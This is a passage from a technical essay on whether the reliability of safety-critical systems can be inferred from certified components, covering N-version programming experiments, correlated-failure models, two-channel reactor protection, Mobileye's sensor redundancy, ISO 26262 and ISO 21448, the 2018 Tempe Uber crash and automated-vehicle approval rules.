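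Advocates of modular certification reply that a property of the whole can still follow from properties of the parts, provided the parts can influence each other only in known ways and the contracts cover those ways. Rushby concedes Leveson's general point, since his tyre example makes the same case, but he claims that engineers can build a system in which partitioning blocks any influence the contracts don't cover. In the lander, a contract for the leg sensor that mentioned the false signal would have visibly conflicted with the software's assumption, and someone connecting the two could have caught the conflict before launch.

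That reply works only if somebody writes the assumption down. The specification for the lander's software didn't mention the false signals, so a proof that the software met its specification would have succeeded. To choose what belongs in a contract, an engineer has to study the whole craft and learn what could harm it. Contracts can reduce the work of checking a system once its hazards are known, and they make parts easier to replace later, but they don't remove the need for the system-level hazard analysis that Leveson calls for.

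### Components that learn from data

Development assurance traces each requirement to the code that implements it. This does little for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights learned from training data. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. Under this guidance, applicants should define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it completely enough, and bound how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its development data. EASA proposed a first set of formal specifications in November 2025. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The second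 kind is harder to assure because its behaviour can change after approval.

Unlike ordinary software, a trained network comes with a measured error rate, but that rate alone is not enough for a fault tree, because it is an average over the test data and errors on similar inputs tend to occur together. Suppose a network looks for the runway in ten camera images a second and misses it in 1 image out of 1,000, and the landing system loses its guidance only after three misses in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen about once in 28,000 hours. But successive images are nearly identical, so glare that hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next. At the same error rate, the network would miss the runway 36 times an hour, and if the misses always came in threes, the system would lose its guidance 12 times an hour. To estimate the actual rate, the applicant has to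 test whole approaches and count how often three misses occur in a row.

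## Independently written programs that failed together

Copies of one program share its errors, so a manufacturer may have separate teams write programs to the same specification, then run them side by side and accept the majority's answer. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of programs. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

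Advocates of the method expected separate teams to make different mistakes, and analysts multiplied the programs' failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. If they were, even mediocre programs would together make a very reliable system, and one proposal was to buy such programs by mail order from hobbyists.

### The launch-interceptor experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at one university in Virginia and one in California wrote 27 programs to a single specification. Each program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in its specification. The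 students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and sent their questions by e-mail.

Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. This acceptance test served as the component certificate. Passing all 200 cases gives 95% confidence that a program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 results, and they counted the run as a failure if any result differed from the output of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

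The programs were more reliable than their certificates could show. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656 of the million. The programs averaged 702 failures each. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about 127.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, let K be the number of inputs, out of n, on which at least two programs fail, and let P be the probability of such an input under independence. The statistic

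z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

measures the gap in standard deviations, and under independence it would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time. Its value was 100.51. The larger coincidences are even harder to attribute to chance. On 704 inputs at least three programs failed, and on two inputs eight did, whereas independence predicts less than one input in the whole million with three or more failures.

The published counts also show how much a backup or a vote would have helped on average:

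| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | Predicted under independence |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, at least two wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

Voting among three programs therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut the rate by a factor of more than 600.

The pairs behind these averages differed widely. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of them. Program 20 would have been useless as a backup for program 8, so this pair reached the worst case that separate certificates allow. Programs 6 and 22, also from different universities, failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the programs' individual failure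 rates.

Reading the code would not have shown whether the programs would fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results at limited precision. This shared mistake caused more than one program to fail on the same input only eight times. In other cases, mistakes in apparently unrelated parts of two programs made both fail on the same inputs.

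### The criticisms and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics complained that the programs were casual classroom work and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already done their own testing and that the 200 cases only checked whether a program could enter the experiment. They also pointed to the programs' low failure rates. In one of the UCLA experiments, the average program failed on 27% of its inputs, although those inputs may have been deliberately hard.

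Avizienis also cited a later UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But as the cosine error shows, a count of identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. They added that the 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms, so the six programs were nearly the same design in different languages.

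Critics also objected to the definition of failure. If two of three programs are wrong in different ways, the voter finds no majority and can at least raise an alarm, so the critics wanted to count only cases in which the wrong answers agreed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when it should. Which definition is better depends on the application, because the Gothenburg signals could safely turn red when the programs disagreed, but an aircraft in flight may have no equivalent safe state.

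The best evidence against the critics came from a repeat of the experiment. A group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reported the results and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Both experiments used small programs written by students, and nobody knows how far the numbers apply to industrial software. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their problem and that designers should not rely on it for critical systems without further evidence.

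They did not claim that the method is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions were on average more reliable than single programs. However, some three-program voting systems in the 1986 experiment did worse than some single programs. Airbus later used different programs in the A320, but the aircraft's certification did not depend on any benefit from them. Boeing decided against the method for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in requirements. The other traditional objection, cost, has weakened. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models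 can write them cheaply, though language models may also fail on the same tasks.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already found an explanation that requires no contact between the teams. Consider all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. Let the difficulty θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x. Each team's program is a random draw from this population, and the input X is a random draw from the inputs that occur in use. Writing E for the average over inputs and Var for the variance:

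P(one program fails) = E[θ(X)]

P(both fail on a given input x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct for a given input because the teams work independently. In use, however, the next input is unknown. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The variance term measures this effect. Because a variance is never negative, such a pair can on average do no better than independence, and it matches independence only if all inputs are equally difficult.

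Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and that a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, while only one program in a million fails on any other input. The average program then fails on about 1 input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 1 input in a million. The actual rate is about 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the variance in difficulty between inputs. Adding the second program reduces the failure rate by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. More generally, if failures occur only on a share s of the inputs, and those inputs are equally difficult, assuming independence underestimates the rate of joint failure by a factor of 1/s.

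The same formula fits the 1986 data. Two programs chosen at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, and the product of the average failure rates accounts for only 0.4 of those 13.

In one example, Eckhardt and Lee assumed that about 1% of inputs cause all the failures and that between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of these inputs, so that a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would then need 17 programs to bring its failure probability below 1 in a billion, whereas the independence formula gives five. Adding programs can also make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on certain inputs, a single program has a 60% chance of failing on them, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of programs grows.

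In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends this argument from software to hardware whose failure probability varies with its surroundings. If heat makes pumps unreliable, two pumps will tend to fail together on hot days even if neither affects the other.

### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a maker requires the teams to use different methods, such as different languages or forms of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the same reasoning gives

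P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] × E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Even a small overlap between the two methods' hard inputs prevents a pair of programs from doing better than independence. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard under each method, a tenth of a method's programs fail on each of its hard inputs, and there are no other failures. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard under B, both programs fail on 1 input in 20,000, which is fifty times the prediction from independence. The pair does better than independence only if fewer than 1 in 100 of A's hard inputs are hard under B. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from two sets of experimental data.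 It was positive in the 1986 data and negative in an experiment that used errors planted by researchers. Littlewood and colleagues consider that experiment rather contrived.

Using different methods may still help when the covariance is positive. Because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. A maker who doesn't know which method is better therefore does at least as well, on average, by using both as by picking one. If one method is known to be much worse, two programs from the better method may be safer. When three programs vote, mixing methods can increase the failure rate even if all the methods are equally reliable on average.

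### Development, certification and failure

The word "independent" has meant three different things in this dispute. Independent development means the teams do not influence each other. At best, it makes failures independent for each given input, as in the Eckhardt and Lee model. Independent certification means testing each program separately, perhaps with separate test cases, which can give a correct failure rate for each. Statistically independent failure means that, over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both programs fail equals the product of their failure rates.

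Programs 8 and 20 had the first two and lacked the third. Their programmers worked some 3,000 miles apart, and each program passed its own acceptance test. Stricter certification would not necessarily have helped. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who choose test cases may overlook the same things as programmers. Testing two programs against each other to save money is also risky, because treating agreement as proof that both are right misses every case in which they make the same error.

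Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at the level of reliability life-critical systems need. They also conclude that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to justify adopting it as an axiom.

### When one channel may be perfect

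Some systems can avoid the problem with a method that grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Its original target was to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a study found that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it does not depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor.

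Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, propose a different kind of claim for the simple channel. Instead of a failure rate, its certificate would state the probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains a design fault that could ever cause a critical failure. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. The system can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

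P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying p_A by p_B doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. In the Eckhardt and Lee model, failures coincide because both programs receive the same hard input. But whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, so it doesn't depend on the input. If A's failure rate, p_A, is 1 in 1,000 and the probability that B is imperfect, p_B, is 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. If 1 in 100 had instead been B's certified failure rate, the bound for the pair would be no better than A's 1 in 1,000.

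The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state, and very little machinery connects them. A fault in a shared part could defeat both.
- The safety requirement is correct. A channel that perfectly meets the wrong requirement is not perfect in the sense used here.
- The calculation covers design faults. An engineer has to add physical failures, such as a broken relay, separately.
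- The bound applies to failures to act. With two channels that can each trigger a shutdown, unnecessary shutdowns may become more frequent, and they need their own analysis.

A shared software component caused an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008. The component filtered readings of the wing's angle to the air and handled false spikes badly. It had no backup with a different design, although the aircraft used different programs elsewhere.

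The hardest step is finding a value for p_B. Littlewood and Rushby interpret it as the share of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might produce for the same problem. An assessor can draw on a formal specification, a proof that the design satisfies it and tests without failures, but has to judge what value this evidence supports. The judgements about p_A and p_B may also be linked, since a misunderstanding of the reactor could undermine both. If the assessor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a misunderstanding that would make both channels fail on every demand, the bound in the example rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound that allows for such links.

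Perfection is a strong claim even for a simple device. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect", or nearly perfect, channel. If channel B fails on at most a share ε of demands, those failures add at most ε to the bound. In the example, ε would have to be well below 1 in 100,000 to leave the result almost unchanged. Testing alone would require about 460,000 failure-free trials to show with 99% confidence that B fails on no more than even 1 in 100,000 demands.

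## Automated cars: separate sensing channels and component requirements

A car's driving record is evidence about the whole car, including parts that were overlooked in certification, but the record has to be very long. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

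That case requires the least driving because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. Rates of more frequent events take much less driving to test. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that the cars match the human rate. As cars improve, failures become rarer and each further claim takes longer to prove.

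When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, Waymo, had reported more than 100 million miles without a human driver by late 2025. Those miles are enough for useful comparisons of injury rates, but Waymo could collect them only by first putting the cars on public roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list of safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation treats mileage as the only evidence about a car, although no company would build one without many other precautions. The better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The researcher concedes that strong claims would still be hard to prove, and that confidence after many safe miles depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Companies therefore have good reason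 to look for evidence about components.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies cameras and chips for driver assistance, proposes to replace most of the test driving needed to validate an automated car with a calculation based on two separate sensing channels. It built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, other companies often use sensors that complement each other and combine their data into a single model of the surroundings, so engineers can validate only the combination. Mobileye instead has each channel detect everything and build a complete model by itself, so engineers can validate each channel separately. Mobileye then multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object to get the probability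 that the whole system misses it.

A news article carried by MacSurfer reports the company's example. If each channel makes a serious sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, both should err together no more than about once in 900 million hours (30,000 × 30,000). Showing a rate of 1 in 30,000 hours at 95% confidence takes about 90,000 error-free hours, or 180,000 for the two channels. Showing a rate of 1 in 900 million hours directly would take 2.7 billion error-free hours, 15,000 times as many. However, certifying the channels separately lowers the overall confidence to 90%, because either certificate may be wrong.

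Mobileye compares tens of thousands of hours of validation for one channel with hundreds of millions for a combined system, although its *AV safety demands true redundancy* puts the second figure only in the millions. The method also reduces the work needed after an update, because engineers who changed the camera software would revalidate the camera channel and keep the evidence for the other.

If the channels were independent, the product of their error probabilities would overstate the risk, because it counts two errors as joint whenever they fall in the same hour, while a car is in danger only if they overlap. If each error lasted one second, errors in independent channels would overlap about once in 1.6 trillion hours. Any realistic risk of joint error therefore comes from dependence between the channels.

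The simple product also covers only one kind of error. A channel can miss a real object, or it can report a "ghost", an object that isn't there, and make the car brake hard in front of following traffic. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, a miss requires both channels to fail, but a ghost in either one is enough, so for ghosts the two channels form a chain. Requiring both channels to agree before braking makes ghosts less likely to trigger it, but then a miss by either channel is enough to keep the car from braking for a real object.

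*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which gives the mathematics behind the company's approach, avoids this with three sub-systems and a majority vote. The paper doesn't assume full independence. It assumes that for any two sub-systems, and for each kind of error,

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

where c is a constant. Full independence satisfies the condition with c = 1. If each sub-system misses a dangerous situation with probability at most p, then each pair misses it together with probability at most cp². The vote fails only if at least one of the three pairs fails, so the union bound gives at most 3cp². Ghosts add the same amount, for a total of 6cp².

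The paper's target is one serious sensing error in a billion hours. With c = 1, each sub-system is allowed about one error of each kind per 77,000 hours, which is the basis for the paper's claim that around 100,000 examples can replace a billion. With c = 100, the limit is about one per 775,000 hours. Because the required reliability rises only with the square root of c, a maker could assume a rather pessimistic value and still avoid a great deal of driving.

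Testing the sub-systems separately cannot establish any value of c below 1/p. Two sub-systems that always err together satisfy the condition with c = 1/p, and the bound for the pair is then p, no better than the bound for one sub-system alone. To establish a small c by driving, engineers would have to show that joint errors are rarer than one in billions of hours, which is the test the method was meant to avoid. Running both channels on the same recordings would reveal some joint errors, but even 90,000 hours of recordings without one would support a bound of only about 1 in 30,000 hours.

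### Adding a shared cause

The two channels discussed earlier each miss a critical object once in 30,000 hours. We now assume that a small share of each channel's misses has a cause that also makes the other miss the object, and that the rest are independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Average time between joint misses | Value of c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 million hours | 1 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 450 million hours | 2 |
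| 1 in 1,000 | 29 million hours | 31 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 million hours | about 300 |
| All | 30,000 hours | 30,000 |

The system stays within a factor of two of the claimed figure only if no more than 1 miss in 30,000 has a common cause. That limit is as small as the hourly error rate. An error-free validation run contains no misses, so it cannot be used to estimate the fraction that share a cause.

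The second channel can still be valuable when the claim fails. If the channels share 1 miss in 100, the pair errs a hundred times less often than either channel alone, or once in 3 million hours. At 25 miles an hour, the 2013 US traffic death rate was about one death per 3.7 million hours. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. Not every crash is fatal, but the pair would still be far from making automated cars several orders of magnitude safer than human drivers, which the company thinks is necessary.

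The 2017 paper gives physical reasons for a small c. Bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, while metallic objects that cause radar errors are unlikely to affect cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper they should fail differently, with the camera missing objects and the lidar producing false detections from particles in the air. The car is also expected to slow down when its sensors detect poor conditions, which would make an unnecessary stop less harmful.

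These are good reasons to expect less dependence than between two cameras, but they don't establish how much less. As with separately written programs, difficult inputs can make both channels fail together even if the channels never interact. If both channels err only during the 1% of hours with the worst weather, and independently within those hours, c is already 100. A wrong map or faulty clock shared by both channels would add dependence unrelated to the physics of sensing. In small experiments, neural networks trained to recognise the same digits tended to err together even when they had separate training data and different designs. Giving them different views of the object reduced the correlation further, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Recognising digits is very different from sensing traffic, and the 2017 paper reports no measured c for real sensors.

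Mobileye has since extended the vote to outputs that aren't simply yes or no. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe a "Primary-Guardian-Fallback" design in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. A primary system might predict where the lane runs, and a guardian checks whether the prediction is valid. If it isn't, the car uses a fallback system's prediction. The result is wrong only when at least two of the three are wrong: either the guardian accepts a bad primary prediction, or the car switches to a bad fallback prediction after the primary or the guardian has erred. If each errs with probability at most ε and the errors are independent, the result is wrong with probability at most 3ε². The bound still depends on independence, because a guardian with the same blind spot as the primary would accept the errors that blind spot causes.

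The same presentation argues that separate channels are easier to train as well as to validate. A single network that takes input from all the sensors may learn to rely on the simple ones and never make full use of the camera. However, the supporting theorem concerns an artificial example in which the sensors' errors are independent by construction. TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye's planned robotaxis will also use independent sensing systems running in parallel. Mobileye's founders no longer base their safety claim on error rates alone. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) states that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient, and that a company must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

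### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, has its own rule for redundant components. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could prevent it. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the most demanding. Like the software levels in aviation, an ASIL mainly sets how carefully engineers must specify, build and test a system or component. For hardware, there are also target failure rates: random faults should violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours for level D, and less than once in 10 million for B.

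Because developing a complex component to level D is expensive, the standard lets engineers split one requirement between two redundant elements. A level D requirement may become two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one with only ordinary quality control. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

Two level B elements can together meet level D only because of the second condition, independence. If each element failed once in 10 million hours, independent elements would fail together about once in 100 trillion hours, far less often than level D allows. Without independence, they could fail together once in 10 million hours, ten times too often. To guard against this, the standard keeps the hardware target for the whole function at the original level after the split and requires engineers to analyse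 dependent failures. They look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, a common software library or the same calibration mistake, and for failures that could spread from one element to the other. Two copies of the same software don't normally count as independent. As with airliners, the analysis produces a judgement about independence, not a measured probability of joint failure.

Sensor channels that vote may not qualify for lower integrity requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a braking function at integrity level B that acts on the majority vote of its sensor channels. Voting reduces both missed objects and false detections, which matter because unnecessary emergency braking would violate a different safety requirement. The paper still assigns level B to every requirement in the design and concludes that each channel must keep its original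 integrity level. One explanation is that a single channel in a two-out-of-three vote cannot trigger the brakes, so no channel meets the requirement alone.

The paper's more elaborate example is BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives under limited conditions with a human ready to take over. A "comfort channel" combines data from all the sensors and does the normal driving, which allows a smooth ride. The individual sensor channels provide separate safety limits, and the car switches to a safe fallback path if it violates two or more of them.

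### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers things that break or contain errors. ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that can occur even when a component works exactly as specified, as when a camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who relies on a system beyond its limits. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) roughly describes ISO 21448 as being about the safety of the driver, here meaning the automated system, and ISO 26262 as being about the safety of the more traditional electronics.

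The distinction affects Mobileye's argument because its most worrying joint errors involve no fault. Engineers could confirm that two channels share no components and still overlook a scene in which both err while working as designed. Under ISO 21448, they search for such triggering conditions, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptable level. They also have to reduce the number of unidentified hazardous situations. Component certificates don't cover these, because their test conditions are based on situations somebody has already thought of.

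### Proving and disproving safety from one component

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show how a component's measured performance can support a claim about the vehicle without assuming independence. Their car travels at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. A perception system estimates the distance to the nearest object several times a second, and the car brakes as hard as the road allows when an estimate falls below a threshold.

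Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), gets ten distance estimates a second, and starts braking when an estimate is below 36 metres. On a dry road it needs about 29 metres to stop, so a correct estimate can still prevent a collision during the 7 metres before that point. The car moves 2 metres between estimates, so the system gets at least three estimates in those 7 metres.

The estimates back each other up, so the car hits the object only if all of them are too long. Nobody knows how strongly errors in successive frames depend on each other, so the paper uses the worst-case bound for a redundancy, which here is the error probability of the best single estimate. That bound is good enough in this case, because the target is modest and objects on the road are rare:

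collisions per km ≤ (objects per km) × (probability that the best estimate fails)

A car meets a target of less than one collision per 100,000 km if road data show fewer than one object per 100 km and tests show that the last estimate in the buffer fails less than 1 time in 1,000. The expected rate is then below 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 collisions per km. This component error rate is sufficient for the car to meet the target whatever the dependence between frames, provided that the tests contain the same mix of objects as the road. If each measurement has 95% confidence, the result holds with 90% confidence.

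A component can also miss the sufficient condition without being unsafe, because the worst-case assumption may be too harsh. To prove that a system is unsafe, the paper instead makes the favourable assumptions that there is one extra estimate and that errors are independent. In the example, all four estimates then fail with probability at least q⁴, where q is the error probability of the best one. If there is one object per 100 km, meeting the target requires q⁴ ≤ 0.001, so q must be no more than about 0.18. This condition is necessary, so a system whose best estimate is wrong more than about 18% of the time fails the target even if its errors are independent.

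Between 0.1% and 18%, tests of single frames are inconclusive, and engineers would have to measure whole approaches to an object. The car could do better than it would under independence if errors in one frame made errors in the next less likely. The authors think a positive link between errors in neighbouring frames is much more plausible, and would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims otherwise.

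Testing the components separately can require much less data than testing the complete car. In one of the paper's examples, the target is less than one collision per million km at 90% confidence, and both true rates are half their permitted limits. About 15,900 samples of the perception system and 26,500 km of road observations give each measurement an 80% chance of success. Meeting the same target by driving the complete car would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision. The road data can come from public sources and be reused for other vehicles. The perception samples need more careful selection, because using only frames in which the system reports a nearby object leaves out those in which it missed the object and makes the error rate look too low.

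The proof also depends on assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, none of which a test of perception can check.

- The brakes always work. If they failed on 1 approach in 10,000, the bound would rise from 1 to 1.1 collisions per 100,000 km, and the car would no longer be certain to meet the target.
- The road has the friction that the operational design domain specifies. On a wet road with a little over half the grip, the car in the example would need about 51 metres to stop. With flawless perception and the same threshold, it would still hit the object at about 40 km/h.
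- Unnecessary braking does no harm. The model has no following traffic, so it ignores rear-end collisions.
- Objects don't move, and the car approaches each one at the stated speed with enough distance to react.

The authors call the example educational and do not claim it is realistic. Applying it to city traffic would require similar arguments for moving objects, steering and predicting what other people will do.

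### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and driving software. Eight days later, in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, Shashua (2018) used the crash as an example of how hard it is to interpret sensor data. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, which ended in 2019, found that the sensors had detected her in good time and that the danger came from what happened after detection.

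The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

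The software did not recognise an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking so that the software could verify the danger or the operator could take over. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and in that case the design called for a warning sound and gentle slowing instead of full braking. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation that ignores the time the brakes take to respond, full braking a second earlier would not have prevented the collision but would have cut the impact speed from about 40 to under 20 miles an hour.

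The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation switched them off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. With that system off, the only backup left was the human operator, who was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

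The car nominally had three defences: Uber's software, Volvo's factory braking system and the operator. Even a correct certificate for the Volvo system would have been irrelevant, because the system was off. The other two defences depended on each other. The software's one-second delay in braking was tolerable only if the operator was watching, and the operator got no alarm until the delay was over. An assume-guarantee contract for the braking function would have had to include the assumption that an attentive person could react within that second. Checking this assumption would have required studying how operators behave after hours of uneventful driving, which a separate test of the software could not show. Uber later removed the delay and changed the radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

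### Approval of the whole vehicle

European approval rules require evidence about the assembled vehicle as well as its parts. UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver stands ready to take over. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and development process, and the vehicle must pass tests on a track and on public roads.

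The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) goes further by requiring a manufacturer to describe the operational design domain, identify the traffic scenarios the vehicle may meet there and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that the simulation is credible. All manufacturers must report on safety after their vehicles enter service. Component tests can support the safety case for a vehicle but cannot replace it. Negotiators drafted a similar but broader UN regulation for adoption in 2026, which calls for a written safety case for the complete driving system.

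The EU regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative level of acceptable risk, but manufacturers may propose other measures. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, so an applicant has to combine vehicle tests with arguments about components. The authority has to judge whether the assumptions connecting the two are sound.

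Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver, and the government planned to put the full scheme into operation in 2027. In the United States, federal safety law has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, while states such as California issue permits for driverless operation. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. As a result, the federal government gets much of its evidence about whole vehicles after they are on the road.

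## Learned perception feeding a verified controller

The controller in an automated vehicle is often a short program that acts on a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed, so engineers can prove how it will behave. They can't do the same for a neural network that extracts those numbers from a camera image, because nobody has an exact description of how the world produces the image. A common workaround is to prove that the controller is safe as long as the network's error stays below a limit, and to estimate from data how often it does.

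### From an error bound to a safe loop

Suppose a car must never come within 5 metres of the car in front, and it can always avoid this by braking fully once the gap shrinks to 12 metres. A network estimates the gap from camera images. If its estimates are never off by more than half a metre, a controller that brakes fully whenever the estimate is 12.5 metres or less will be braking by the time the true gap is 12 metres. Only the half-metre limit is uncertain. If the network stays within that limit throughout 99% of drives, the car never comes within 5 metres of the car in front on at least 99% of drives.

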